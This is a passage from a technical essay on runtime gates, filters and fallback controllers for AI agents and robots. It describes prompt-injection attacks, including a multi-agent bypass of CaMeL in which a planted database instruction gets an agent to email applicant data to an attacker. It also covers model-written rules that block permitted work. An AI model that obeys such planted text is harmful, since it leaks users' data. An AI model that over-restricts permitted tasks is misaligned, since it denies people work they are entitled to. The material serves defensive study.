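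A simulated robot constrained by human-written rules carried out no hazardous instructions in any of ten categories. Without the rules, it had carried out more than half in some categories, including 79% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With the rules, its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Because the rules were based on descriptions of the hazards in the test, this result is weak evidence of how well they would work against hazards that nobody described. Checking a condition took 1 to 3 milliseconds in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds, so speed is not an obstacle to using such rules.

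Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. These rules were right 96% of the times they stopped the robot, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. One rule banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water the plants. Another did not prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. A fixed check applies flawed rules like these as reliably as it applies good ones.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write new rules for every task and use fixed code to limit how the rules can change. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The model first writes a rule that allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow reading email and posting to Slack. An SMT solver, a program that settles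 logical questions about formulas, then compares the two sets of rules:

no approval needed if (calls the new rules allow) ⊆ (calls the old rules allow)

The new rules allow more than the old ones, so they need approval. Later the agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the rule to posts addressed to that name. This change takes effect automatically. If one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, no rule allows the agent to do so. Even if the instruction leads the model to propose such a rule, the solver detects that it would allow more than the current rules, and the system requires approval.

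On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 39.9% without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another test, ASB, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. But in these tests the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check could not stop anything. The results are therefore evidence that a model can write sensible narrow rules, but not evidence for the guarantee. The initial rules, which the model writes before it reads anything untrusted, alone cut the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, which seems manageable to review.

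*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people find hard to write. The same objection applies to every gate in this section. The solver can show that new rules allow no more than the old ones, but not that the old ones were correct.

### The same rule as an instruction and as a gate

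*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether, when a model can write down the correct rule, it is enough to put that rule in the agent's instructions. One of the test environments, ScienceWorld, simulates school science experiments in text. In some of its tasks, the agent has to select the thermometer before the object to be measured, and the wrong order can end the experiment at once.

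In MetaAct, a language model analyzes successful and failed runs and proposes a rule by choosing one of six fixed types and filling in the details. A fixed program turns the rule into a check and tries it on recorded runs. It accepts the rule only if the check would have blocked an action in at least 30% of the failed runs, while blocking at most 15% of the actions that had an effect and at most 10% of the actions in successful runs. The model needed examples of success, because in an early trial with only failures, its rule wrongly blocked 61% of the successful runs.

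| Share of runs that broke the rule | No added rule | Rule in the instructions | Rule as a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 40% | 39% | 1% |

The same check enforced the rule and counted the violations, so the last column is weaker evidence than it appears. The middle column is more informative because it shows that agents given the correct rule broke it about as often as before. Task scores are a more independent measure, and with the gate they rose by 10.1 points in ScienceWorld and 8.0 in WebShop. A gate can therefore improve an agent's work when it prevents mistakes that would have ended the task.

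However, the system found acceptable rules for only 10 of ScienceWorld's 30 types of task. When Zhao and colleagues combined many accepted rules whose scopes overlapped, the share of blocked actions rose from 35% to 51%, so rules that are harmless individually can seriously obstruct an agent when combined. In their comparison, an agent using AgentSpec with rules written by a language model completed 34% of a set of household tasks, compared with 80% for a plain agent. A competitor ran this test of AgentSpec, but the result is consistent with the overly broad rules that Wang and colleagues themselves found. MetaAct's rules also mostly prevent wasted or badly ordered steps, so the results are better evidence of whether agents follow rules than of whether the rules prevent harm.

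### A record of where the text came from

A gate with fixed rules can record where text came from, but it can't tell whether the text is malicious. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on such records and uses two language models and a fixed interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The reading model handles untrusted material, such as the text of emails, but has no tools. The interpreter runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted sources, and can check rules before each tool call. Text in an email can change the content of a summary, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email.

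*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss of performance in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They gave each agent its own CaMeL and tested five models. On their extended version of AgentDojo, the average share of successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, the task success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is partly because the planner has to write its program before anyone knows what the data look like.

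Nearly all the successful attacks on unprotected agents were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test adding CaMeL brought drawbacks and no measurable benefit. These were fixed attacks, though, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model tested.

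They also found a way around the protection. A user asked a group of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applicants over Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent read the database and passed the text to the coordinating agent, which put it into its request to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that messaged Julie and emailed the data to the attacker.

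Each interpreter had worked correctly, but the record of where the text came from was lost when one agent passed it to another. The fix was to give agents separate channels for instructions and data, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains text from a tool. With this change, no attacks succeeded, but task success fell by another 3.2 points on average.

CaMeL provides trustworthy information about who is asking, which the A20 gate lacked. Fixed code can then check where a request came from instead of what it means, which would require judgment. Untrusted text can still influence what happens. If the planner's program pays invoices marked "urgent" today and all others next week, a scammer can get an invoice paid today by writing "urgent" on it.

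### Harm within the rules

An action can satisfy every rule and still do harm. Bhattarai and Vu point out that their gate would not stop a user who is allowed to send email from sending harmful email. Shi and colleagues exclude from their scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid ones. They also exclude attacks that affect only what the agent writes to the user.

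The invoice assistant's rules have the same gap. Suppose a supplier on the approved list starts sending invoices for goods it never delivered, each for $1,999. The assistant pays one a day, and the gate works as designed when it allows each payment, because the supplier is approved and the amount is within the $2,000 limit. After 30 days the firm has lost $59,970.

The objection is correct, but it matters more for some kinds of harm than for others. The firm could have worked out in advance the most it could lose through payments by multiplying the daily limit by the number of days before someone checks the accounts. If that is too much, it can add a monthly limit of $10,000 or check the accounts every week. These rules limit the losses from fraud without having to detect it. The firm can't do the same calculation for the assistant's emails, because a single misleading message could drive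 away its biggest customer, even with a limit of 50 emails a day.

A related objection is that good rules are too hard to write. Bhattarai and Vu reply that training a model to behave safely runs into the same difficulty. That is true, but a list of rules can still miss some harms. A learned judge can catch harms that nobody thought to list, and the fixed gate can limit the damage when the judge is wrong. This works only if a payment has to pass both and the judge cannot override the gate. An invoice that fools the judge can then cost the firm no more than what is left of the day's limit.

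## What happens after the gate blocks

The way a gate blocks an action can cause harm, even when the action should be blocked. When a payments gate stops a transfer, no money moves. The A20 gate had no way to stop the processor's memory access, so when it blocked, the access went ahead at a different address and the program got no error message.

### A write that lands on the interrupt table

Suppose a DOS program keeps data above one megabyte, and another program has left the gate blocking. When the first program copies data to 0x100000, the data lands at address 0, the start of the interrupt table. This table takes up the first 1,024 bytes of a PC's memory and has 256 four-byte entries. Each entry gives the address of the code the processor should run when a particular event occurs.

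Entry 0 is for division errors, such as dividing by zero. Entry 8, which starts at byte 8 × 4 = 32, is for the timer, which interrupts the processor about 18 times a second. If the program copies more than 32 bytes, it starts to overwrite the timer's entry. Within about 55 milliseconds the timer goes off, and the processor jumps to whatever address the copied data forms.

A shorter write can be harder to trace. If the program stores only four bytes at 0x100000, it damages only the entry for division errors, and the computer may run normally for hours until some unrelated program divides by zero. Reading the data back doesn't reveal the mistake, because the gate redirects the read to address 0 as well, and the program gets back exactly what it wrote.

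Some of the table holds code instead of addresses. OS/2 Museum explains that entry 30h, at address 0xC0, and the first byte of the next entry form a five-byte jump instruction that Call 5 uses to reach DOS. A stray write to 0x1000C0 would therefore break Call 5 for every program that used it.

A gate for an AI system can respond to a forbidden action in better ways than the A20 gate does. If the invoice assistant proposes a payment of $2,300 and the limit is $2,000, the gate can refuse the payment and return an error. It can also replace the action, for instance by putting the payment in a manager's queue and telling the assistant so. It should not respond as the A20 gate would, by paying $2,000 and reporting success, because the assistant would then record the invoice as settled while the firm still owed $300.

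Altering a command without telling the controller is less dangerous if the controller measures the result. If a gate lowers the speed of a robot's joint, the neural network can detect from the joint's position sensor that the arm is moving more slowly than commanded. A payments assistant usually has no such independent measurement, so the gate's reply has to be accurate.

### When cutting the power is safe

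For machines, the standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop:

- A *category 0* stop removes power from the motors immediately.
- A *category 1* stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then removes it.
- A *category 2* stop brakes the machine and leaves the power on.

Schneider Electric says the choice of stop category depends on the machine's risk assessment. But a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL quotes the standard as requiring an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1 and to override every other function in every mode. Category 2 is presumably excluded because a motor that still has power can start again if its controller fails.

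Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path, which makes it less likely to hit something nearby, such as the metal of a car body it is reaching into. But a category 1 stop needs working motor control, so Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of the control system has a fault.

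Removing power is safe if the machine then comes to rest and does no harm while stopping or afterwards. An arm bolted to the floor, with brakes that engage when the power fails, usually meets this condition. A heavy saw blade that spins for another minute is still dangerous until it stops. Schneider Electric warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts down.

A walking humanoid robot also fails the condition, because it needs its motors to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that cutting power to a 150-pound humanoid makes it fall, which may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. A rough calculation supports this, since the head of a 1.7-meter robot that topples like a rigid pole hits the floor at about 7 meters per second, or 16 miles per hour.

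Manufacturers of legged robots therefore use other kinds of stop. The emergency button on Rainbow Robotics' four-legged RBQ makes all the joints stiff and slow to move, and the robot stops accepting commands. The company tells users to allow up to about a meter for the robot to stop on flat ground.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains a neural network to bring a humanoid to a safe stop, and other networks to estimate whether a stop is possible from the robot's current position and motion. If it isn't, the robot damps its joints instead. This may well work better than a fixed maneuver, but it puts learned components into the part of the system that should work when learned components fail. No finished international standard settles how a humanoid should stop. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is still a committee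 draft.

### The cutout switches on the 737 MAX

A block can also take away the means of recovery. An airliner's stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, tilts to push the nose up or down. Pilots can adjust it, or *trim* it, with electric switches on the control column or with a wheel beside their seats that moves it through cables.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS could also move the stabilizer. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, MCAS as originally delivered trimmed the nose down when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and either of two sensors showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The pilots could stop or reverse this with their electric switches, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

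The pilots also had two cutout switches, which disconnected the electric trim. On earlier 737s, one of them disconnected only the automatic commands and left the pilots' own trim switches working. HeraldNet's *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* reports that Boeing changed this for the MAX, so that using the cutout disconnected the pilots' electric trim as well as the automation's.

On March 10, 2019, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 soon after takeoff. The crew used the cutout switches, as Boeing had advised after an earlier crash. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* says the flight data confirm this, because the stabilizer no longer responded to electric commands. But the stabilizer was already tilted far toward nose-down, and the crew apparently could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force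 of the air on the tail.

The crew then seem to have switched the electric trim back on, which also reconnected MCAS, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. Satcom Guru's *Trim Cutout with Severe Out-of-Trim Stabilizer can be difficult to recover* (2019) describes an old Boeing technique for this situation, in which pilots briefly release the control column to take some load off the tail and then turn the trim wheel. Releasing the column lets the nose drop, so the plane loses altitude. Boeing's checklist mentioned only in a note at the bottom that pilots could use electric trim to reduce the forces before using the cutout.

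The cutout worked as designed. It stopped MCAS because every electric command went through it, but the pilots needed the same route to recover. A gate at the last point that all paths share therefore needs a separate way through for whoever takes over. If a firm cancels its only bank password after a suspicious payment, neither the assistant nor the bookkeeper can pay anyone, even on payday. A second password that only the bookkeeper holds would avoid this.

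### Switching while recovery is still possible

Engineers who expect a complex controller to make mistakes often use a design called *Simplex*. It combines the complex controller, which may be a neural network, with a verified fallback controller and a rule for switching between them. The switch has to happen early enough for the fallback controller to succeed.

Take a warehouse cart moving toward a wall at 2 meters per second, its top speed. The fallback controller only brakes, at 4 meters per second squared, and the brakes take 0.1 seconds to act. The cart needs this much room:

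distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

2 × 0.1 + 2² / (2 × 4) = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 meters

If the rule triggers only when the wall is 0.5 meters away, the cart travels 0.2 meters before the brakes act. It then has 0.3 meters left and hits the wall at about 1.3 meters per second. The fallback controller works correctly but takes over too late.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety limit, and *recoverable* if the fallback controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. A cart moving at full speed 0.6 meters from the wall is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but certainly will.

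The rule also needs a margin for the time between checks. If it checks the cart ten times a second, the cart can travel another 0.2 meters before the next check, so the rule has to switch at 0.9 meters instead of 0.7.

For an aircraft or a jointed arm, working out every recoverable state in advance may be too hard. The switching rule can instead simulate the fallback maneuver at each step, starting from where the learned controller's next command would put the machine. It allows the command if the simulated machine stays within its limits and ends in a state it can hold indefinitely, such as at rest for a cart or in a level circle for an airplane. Hobbs and colleagues note that such predictions may become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

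The same idea makes it possible to use an unverified fallback controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which the fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands and a fixed program checks it. If a later check fails, the system carries out the last sequence that passed. In simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. A humanoid robot's learned stopping routine could be checked in the same way, but only if the simulation used for the check accurately predicted how the robot's feet would grip the floor.

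The rule must also specify when the learned controller gets control back. If the cart brakes at 0.9 meters and the learned controller takes over as soon as that is safe, it may drive the cart at the wall again, and the two controllers will keep alternating. One solution, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses, is to keep the fallback controller in charge for a minimum time so that the machine can settle.

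*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex guarantees safety only if the switching rule and the fallback controller run correctly. The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three parts run on one computer and it freezes, the cart has no working brake.

### An F-16 that pulls itself up

The best operational evidence for this kind of takeover comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried since late 2014. Here the pilot is the complex controller. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is about to become unavoidable, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

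In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. According to Hobbs and colleagues, Auto GCAS took over around the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

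Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts are undated, so the current total may be higher. They come from the system's developers, but a save is fairly easy to recognize when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive. The laboratory also says that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of those crashes, though the 98% is an estimate rather than a measured result.

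Before the system entered service, its test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Timing was the difficult part, because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and a system that kept pulling them up would be useless. Engineers call these unwanted interventions *nuisances*. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that a good intervention is "timely and aggressive", which means waiting until almost the last moment and then pulling hard.

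A late intervention leaves little room for a pilot to interfere. In an early test program, pilots could always override the system because they insisted on final authority. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research center, quotes test engineer Mark Skoog as saying that a 0.3-second override used up hundreds of feet of extra altitude. This is plausible because the F-16 in the 2016 dive was losing about 900 feet a second. The system on today's F-16s still has an override.

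Auto GCAS shows that a fixed program with one maneuver can save an aircraft when a far more capable pilot fails to. But the pilot isn't working against the system, because he is either unconscious or also trying to avoid the ground. Auto GCAS's record is therefore weaker evidence about a learned controller whose training rewards it for flying where the gate would intervene.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

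The Air Force has also put a gate between neural networks and an aircraft's controls. The X-62A is a highly modified F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental control systems. According to The Air Current, its safety system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental system, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a human pilot on board. The school did not change this safety system when it began flying neural networks in late 2022.

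In 2023, the trials led to the first dogfights between an AI-flown aircraft and a human-piloted one. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Testing every version to normal aviation standards would have taken far longer. If the gate doesn't depend on how the learned pilot works, engineers don't have to verify it again each time they retrain the pilot.

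Kohler also says that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the automatic trips operated, which would be the better measure of how the gate performed. Some automatic trips clearly happened during the aircraft's history. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after one, "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better."

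The team also trained and tested the AI pilots to respect safety limits and combat training rules, according to DefenseScoop (2024), so the good record can't be credited to the gate alone.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that tests continued in April 2026, when an AI pilot used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft 27 times in eight flights. A parallel program tested an outside company's AI pilot and new rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operator. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no figures for how often those rules intervened.

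All these flights relied on a human who could take over a stable aircraft. A drone has nobody on board, so its gate would need a fallback controller that could fly it home.

### Slowing down instead of switching

Simplex leaves the learned controller in full control until the switch, then removes that control entirely. A *control barrier filter* restricts the controller gradually. Let x be the cart's distance from the wall, d the smallest distance allowed, and u the speed at which the cart approaches the wall. The safety margin is h = x − d, which shrinks at rate u.

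The filter requires that the margin never shrink faster than in proportion to its own size:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The rate of change of h is −u, so this becomes:

u ≤ α(x − d)

Here α is a number that engineers choose. If the cart always approaches at the highest speed allowed, the margin after t seconds is its starting value times e^(−αt), which gets smaller and smaller but never reaches zero. The filter compares the learned controller's proposed speed with α(x − d) and passes on the lower of the two. With α = 2 per second and d = 0.5 meters, the limits are:

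| Distance from the wall | Highest approach speed | A command of 0.8 m/s becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

The filter never limits movement away from the wall.

A larger α lets the cart go faster near the wall, but the brakes limit how large α can be. Following the speed limit requires a deceleration of α × u. At 2 meters per second with α = 2, that is 4 meters per second squared, which is the most the brakes can deliver. The cart then begins to slow down 1 meter before it reaches the minimum distance, although hard braking would need only 0.5 meters plus the distance traveled during the delay. The filter uses the extra space to slow the cart more smoothly. This simple version assumes that the cart reaches each new speed immediately, so a real filter needs a larger d to allow for the delay.

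For a machine that moves in several directions, each obstacle gives a similar inequality. The filter solves a small optimization problem many times a second to find the command closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy every inequality.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related filter on the X-62A in September 2024. It mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup maneuver, a level turn of 180 degrees:

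command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is e^(−βh), where β is a positive constant and h measures how far the aircraft is from the point where the backup maneuver would no longer keep it within its limits. Far from that point, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the point itself, λ is one and the backup maneuver has full control.

Over five flights, the filter passed all 14 tests, including ones in which the pilot tried to break the limits. It kept the aircraft between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The aircraft slightly exceeded its limit of four times the force of gravity, because the filter used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed as λ rose and fell.

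A human flew the aircraft in all of these tests. A pilot told to try to break the limits is a reasonable stand-in for a badly behaved AI, but a learned controller could try many more combinations of commands. Singletary runs a company that develops such safety systems, so tests by an outside group would be useful.

### Shields that list the allowed moves

When a controller chooses among a limited number of actions, engineers can compute in advance which ones are safe. They call the result a *shield*. Shields are useful in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, because they can stop the controller from trying dangerous actions during and after training.

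Suppose a cart moves along a track divided into cells, at a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same, and then it moves that many cells toward a wall. A program builds the shield like this:

1. Mark every state in which the cart has hit the wall.
2. Mark every state from which all the possible actions lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing new to mark.
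4. At run time, allow only actions that lead to unmarked states.

With two free cells ahead and a speed of 3, the cart has not crashed. Its best option is to slow to 2, which uses up both cells. On the next step it can slow only to 1, so it hits the wall. The program therefore marks the starting state. With three free cells, the cart can slow to 2, then 1, then 0, and stop without hitting the wall.

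Now suppose the cart has five free cells and a speed of 2. Speeding up to 3 would leave it two cells, which is the marked state, so the shield forbids speeding up. Keeping its speed at 2 leaves three cells, which is enough. The learned controller may choose between keeping its speed and slowing down.

If there are other vehicles on the track, the program has to assume that they make the worst possible moves. It marks a state if, whatever the cart does, some move by the others could lead to a marked state. A model with ten quantities, each with 100 possible values, has 10^20 states. That is far too many to check one by one, so engineers have to simplify the model and may leave out something important.

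### The model and the sensors

All of these methods come with mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees apply to a model of the machine and its surroundings.

| Method | What must be true of the world | What the sensors must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The fallback controller works as predicted from every state the rule counts as recoverable | Position and speed, with errors smaller than the margin |
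| Barrier filter | The machine follows corrected commands quickly enough | The distance to every obstacle that matters |
| Shield | The model includes every move that the machine and its surroundings can make | The correct state at each step |

Small errors can cause a collision. If the warehouse floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 2 meters per second squared, it needs 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 meters to stop, so a rule that switches at 0.9 meters will let it hit the wall. If the wall is made of glass and the cart's camera doesn't detect it, a barrier filter will allow full speed, even though its calculation is correct for the camera's data.

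Engineers can plan for such errors by assuming the worst braking and the largest sensor error they consider possible. The machine is then safer but stops earlier and more often.

Recent robots show how much depends on the sensors. Some now run on *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) added a barrier filter to one such model, π0.5. The filter builds a map of obstacles from the robot's sensors and covers the whole arm and anything it is holding. On a set of simulated tasks called SafeLIBERO, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks. The filter also ran fast enough to protect a real arm while people interfered with its work.

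This is a large improvement from a component that doesn't require retraining the model. But the arm still collided with something in about one run in eleven, so the guarantee did not fully carry over to the robot's behavior. That is far too often for the filter to be the only protection when a robot works beside people.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two other filters for robot models, one based on the geometry of the scene and one that enforces rules based on what the objects are, such as keeping a cup of water away from a laptop. The paper's own filter uses the robot model's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of an image the model is using. This is efficient, but it makes the filter depend on the model it is supposed to check, so it may miss a hand that the model fails to detect.

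### Undoing half-finished work

Software agents have no momentum, but they can be in the middle of something when a gate blocks them. Suppose the invoice assistant handles a new supplier in four steps:

1. Add the supplier to the accounts system.
2. Mark the invoice as paid.
3. Send the payment.
4. Email the supplier to confirm.

If the gate blocks the forbidden payment in step 3 and the assistant stops there, the accounts will wrongly show that the firm has paid the supplier. The error may go unnoticed until the supplier complains.

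Databases have had a remedy since 1987, when Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described *sagas*. A saga pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order. Here it would mark the invoice as unpaid and then remove the supplier.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that adapt this to AI agents. SagaLLM has a language model work out the compensating actions when it plans the task, and STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions that a separate "undo agent" can reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the right compensating action and fill in its details, and the model can get either wrong. This is a serious objection because an undo that deletes the wrong supplier adds a second error to the first. A fixed table that pairs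 each tool with its compensating action would be safer where somebody can write one.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* describes a common sequence for handling errors: retry, then compensate, then escalate to whoever requested the work. Retrying makes sense after a lost connection. It is pointless after a refusal unless something has changed, and it can be harmful if a payment went through but the confirmation was lost. The gate's reply should therefore distinguish between "refused", "failed" and "outcome unknown".

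Most agent systems seem to have no such mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 publications (about 6%). It also warns that an agent that restarts may repeat an earlier action, such as sending a payment.

Some actions can't be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of sending an email. A payment is only slightly easier to reverse, since the firm can ask the supplier for a refund but can't compel one quickly. Undoing an action is harder when several agents work at once. If the payroll program has already used the false entry in the accounts, the payroll stays wrong even after someone corrects the entry.

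*Cordon* (2026) lets the agent change local files freely, because the system can restore them. Anything that leaves the system, such as a message or a network request, waits in a queue until the system has checked the whole task. For the invoice, the assistant would prepare the accounting entries, the payment and the email as drafts. If the gate blocked the payment, the system would discard all three before anyone outside received anything.

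This is the software version of switching while recovery is still possible. A task is recoverable until its first irreversible step, so the gate should check everything it can before that step. The approach doesn't suit every task, because an agent sometimes needs an outside reply before it can plan its next step.

The gate can also block the correction of a mistake. Suppose the assistant pays the wrong supplier $1,500, and the correct payment would take the day's total over $2,000. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes that approving an action should automatically approve its compensating action. However, an agent could then disguise a forbidden action as a correction. The firm can reduce this risk by setting the details of the compensating action, including the amount and the recipient, when the gate approves the original one.

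### Handing the decision to a person

If the system can neither proceed nor undo what it has done, a person has to decide. The X-62A stabilizes itself before it gives control to the pilot. An agent's gate should likewise leave things in a state that will stay stable until a manager responds, which may take a minute or a day.

For most invoices, the gate can keep the payment blocked and alert a second person if nobody has answered by the day before it is due. If nobody answers at all, the firm pays a late fee. But if the payment is for wages or a clinic's medicine, blocking it over a weekend could do more harm than letting a wrong payment through. The firm should decide in advance who handles such cases, because if the gate approved payments automatically after a delay, the assistant could get any payment through by waiting.

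The request to the manager should list the steps the assistant has completed, the steps the system has reversed, the action the gate blocked, and the rule that blocked it. This information should come from the gate's records, because the assistant's account may be wrong. The manager also needs a way to make the payment without the assistant, and should test it before it is needed.

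## How programs, learned controllers and operators adapt to a gate

A gate that stays in place for years changes what people build around it. After IBM added the A20 gate, programmers wrote some software that worked only when the gate was blocking and some that worked only when it was passing. A learned controller can adapt much faster, because every block during training affects the rewards it learns from. The people who run a gated system adapt too, sometimes by switching the gate off or by approving every action it holds for review.

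### A file packer that relied on the gate

EXEPACK, which Microsoft released in early 1985 with its C compiler, made program files smaller by replacing long runs of the same byte with a count. It also added a short routine that restored the program in memory at startup. According to a 1986 email, packing cut one communications program from 80K to 33K.

The routine worked from the top of the program downward, so that it would not overwrite data it had yet to read. To copy as much as possible at a time, it put the end of the data near the top of a 64K segment, which meant that the segment began almost 64K lower. If the data ended at 40K, the segment had to begin at minus 24K, which a 16-bit register stores as FA00. The last byte of the data was then at:

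FA00:FFFF → FA000 + FFFF = 0x109FFF

When the gate blocks A20, this address becomes 0x009FFF, the last byte below 40K, as the routine requires. The routine uses memory above one megabyte if the gate lets A20 through, and the program isn't stored there.

Microsoft Pascal had used the same arrangement on purpose, but Reuben Borman, who worked on Microsoft's linker and confirmed writing EXEPACK, said its reliance on wraparound was unintentional. OS/2 Museum had traced him from the letters "RB" in packed files, which it guessed were initials. The routine could have avoided wraparound by starting the segment at zero whenever the calculation gave a negative number.

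Nobody noticed the fault for about three years because packed programs worked both on older PCs, which wrapped addresses, and on the PC/AT, which normally ran DOS with its gate blocking. Microsoft corrected its linker's packing option in 1988, but every known version of the separate EXEPACK tool has the fault, and programs that customers already owned kept the old routine. IBM had added the gate for software from the early 1980s, but it worked so well that far more software came to depend on it.

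An AI gate could create the same kind of dependence. Suppose the firm's payments gate discards duplicate payments without reporting them. The developers of the next invoice assistant may let it resend any payment it can't confirm, since resending never causes trouble in their tests. If the firm later installs a gate that checks only the payee and the daily limit, the firm will pay some suppliers twice. The developers would notice the duplicates earlier if the original gate reported every payment it discarded.

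### Software that needed the opposite setting

From about 1987, DOS extenders and Microsoft's memory driver HIMEM.SYS needed the gate to pass the A20 signal. When it does, programs can reach the 65,520 bytes just above one megabyte, called the *high memory area*, even in real mode. DOS 5.0, released in 1991, could load much of itself there, which left more ordinary memory for other programs.

This made it common for the gate to be passing while a program started below 64K, in memory that DOS no longer used. A program with the old EXEPACK routine then stopped with the message "Packed file is corrupt", although nothing was wrong with the file.

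Users were lucky to get an error message. The routine has no checksum, but it checks for a particular marker byte before each block of packed data and stops if it finds something else. Programs built with Microsoft's C compiler begin with 16 zero bytes, which put the last marker very near the bottom of the data and made the routine more likely to detect an error. Without those markers, some programs would have started with part of their code damaged.

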